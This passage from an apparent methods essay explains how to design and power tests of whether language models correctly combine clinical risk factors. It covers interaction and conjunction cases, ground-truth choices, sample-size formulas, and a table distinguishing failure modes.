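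Zhou and colleagues also verified that each fact was harmless on its own. A model could not tell the dangerous version from its twin when shown a single page, but it nearly always could when shown all the pages. A clinical test should check each warning sign alone in the same way. Otherwise a model could get the right answer from a single alarming detail, as it can with textbook emergencies.

### Separate tests for accumulation, interaction and conjunction rules

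The eight angina vignettes test accumulation but are a poor test of interaction, because the score assigns no interaction to these three factors. A contrast of zero in log-odds would therefore not show whether the model would recognise a real interaction elsewhere.

To isolate a failure to combine risks, a test must have a correct answer that includes an interaction between them. The NEWS2 oxygen scales provide an example with four cases, in which each patient has an oxygen saturation of 97%.

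| Patient | Breathing air | On extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 0 points | 2 points |
| Target of 88–92% | 0 points | 5 points |

The contrast is 5 − 2 − 0 + 0, or 3 points. A model that missed the interaction would treat both patients on oxygen alike. Because a wrong answer could also come from not knowing the rule, the researcher should first ask the model whether too much oxygen can harm a patient with chronic lung disease.

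A test of whether a model can combine risks needs cases that are dangerous only when every condition is present. Such cases are rare in medicine. Diabetic ketoacidosis requires three conditions, but a patient with acidic blood may need urgent care even without ketones, so the seven incomplete combinations are not all harmless. Dangerous pairings of a person and a treatment, like those in SEAM, are easier to isolate. If a test included each of the eight combinations of three conditions once, only one would be dangerous, and a model that always answered "safe" would get 87.5% right. The test should therefore contain equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, with each harmless case missing one condition, and report the error rates for the two groups separately.

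Comparing rare combinations with common ones at the same risk requires a score with many items, because three factors leave too few combinations.

### What counts as the correct answer

A risk score provides an answer for every version of the case, but it is based only on the facts the score includes. TIMI doesn't include blood pressure, so if a vignette mentioned a dangerously low reading, the score would be too low and the model would be right to give a higher estimate. The fixed part of the case should therefore contain no risk factors that the score leaves out.

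Real outcomes reflect everything that affects a patient's risk, but each patient either has the event or does not, so estimating the risk takes many patients. To estimate a risk of about 20% to within 3 percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 680 patients with that combination of risk factors, or about 5,500 for all eight combinations of three factors. Outcomes also include the effects of treatment. If doctors treat patients with all three factors more aggressively, fewer of them will have heart attacks, and the combination will look less dangerous than it would be without treatment.

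An expert panel can judge cases that no score covers, but its answers are less certain than they appear. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician look again at 15 difficult answers from their triage study, the physician's choice fell within the official range for only 6. Labels from routine care can also be wrong, and *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) notes that a model trained on nurses' triage levels may learn their habits, including their mistakes. It proposes using patients' outcomes and the resources they needed instead.

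A panel may make the same error the test is meant to detect, since people often average evidence. Its judgments are more trustworthy on smaller questions, such as whether one added fact makes a case more or less urgent. The researcher can ask the panel about each effect separately and then combine the answers with a formula. I would use a score for the main test and a panel to check that the vignettes are realistic and the twins are harmless.

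### How many patients and how many runs

Detecting an interaction can take much more data than detecting a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, derives its figure for an interaction half as large as the main effect. In a balanced experiment, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so the ratio of this interaction to its standard error is a quarter as large. Detecting it equally well therefore takes 4², or 16, times the sample. An interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times the sample, and one twice as large needs the same sample as the main effect.

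Language models allow a more efficient design than most human experiments, because the same patient can appear in every version. Differences between patients that affect all the versions equally then cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and extending it to the four answers in an interaction contrast gives

n = (2.8 / d)² × (v + 4r / K)

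for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d percentage points at the usual significance level. Here n is the number of different base patients, v is how much the true contrast varies between patients (as a variance), r is the variance between repeated runs of one prompt, and K is the number of runs per version.

Suppose the contrast has a standard deviation of 10 points between patients and 8 points between runs. Accumulation and the strongest-factor rule differ by 6.7 points (+1.8 versus −4.9) for two of the angina patient's factors.

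| Difference to detect | One run per version | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 points | 63 patients | 27 | 18 |
| 3 points | 311 patients | 132 | 88 |

Repeating runs helps, but it can't replace testing a variety of patients. A researcher who ran one asthma case a thousand times would learn a lot about how the model handles that case but little about how it handles asthma in general. The analysis must also keep repeated answers to the same question grouped, because treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this by resampling all the answers to a question together.

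Too few runs can also mislead when the question is about a single case. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on brand recommendations, calculates that five runs per condition had at most about a one in four chance of detecting even a large effect. *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?* (Sommet, Weissman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the required sample also depends on the interaction's shape, and that fixing the exact comparison in advance increases the chance of detecting the interaction. For the angina patient, that means naming the scale, the contrast and the value each rule predicts before running the model.

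### Telling the failures apart

| Failure | Comparison that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Missing a risk factor | The model leaves it out when asked to list the warning signs, and supplying the list corrects the estimate. |
| Noticing a factor but not using it | The model lists the factor, but two cases that differ only in that fact get the same estimate. |
| Wrong base rate | All eight estimates are wrong by about the same amount in log-odds. |
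| Wrong weights | Estimates for single factors are wrong, but joint estimates match what they imply. |
| Arithmetic error | A program gets the right answer from the model's own base rate and likelihood ratios. |
| Strongest-factor rule | Two or three equally strong factors get the same estimate as one. |
| Averaging | Adding a weak warning sign in place of neutral filler lowers the estimate. |
| Adding percentages | With strong factors, the joint estimate equals the sum of the separate increases. |
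| Counting warning signs | Cases with equally many signs but different total risks get the same estimate. |
| Ignoring protective factors | Adding a fact with a known protective effect leaves the estimate unchanged. |
| Missing an interaction | The model passes the accumulation test and knows the relevant rule, but gives a factor the same effect in both contexts. |
| Missing a conjunction | The model treats the full combination like its harmless twins, but recognises the danger when someone states it. |
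| Indiscriminate alarm | Harmless twins get the same urgent advice as the dangerous cases. |
| Wrong threshold for action | The probability is right but the action is wrong, and stating the costs corrects it. |
| Answer-format error | The same case gets different advice in free text and as a forced letter, on a scale that can express both. |
| Reliance on familiar cases | Estimates are worse for rare combinations than for common ones with the same risk. |
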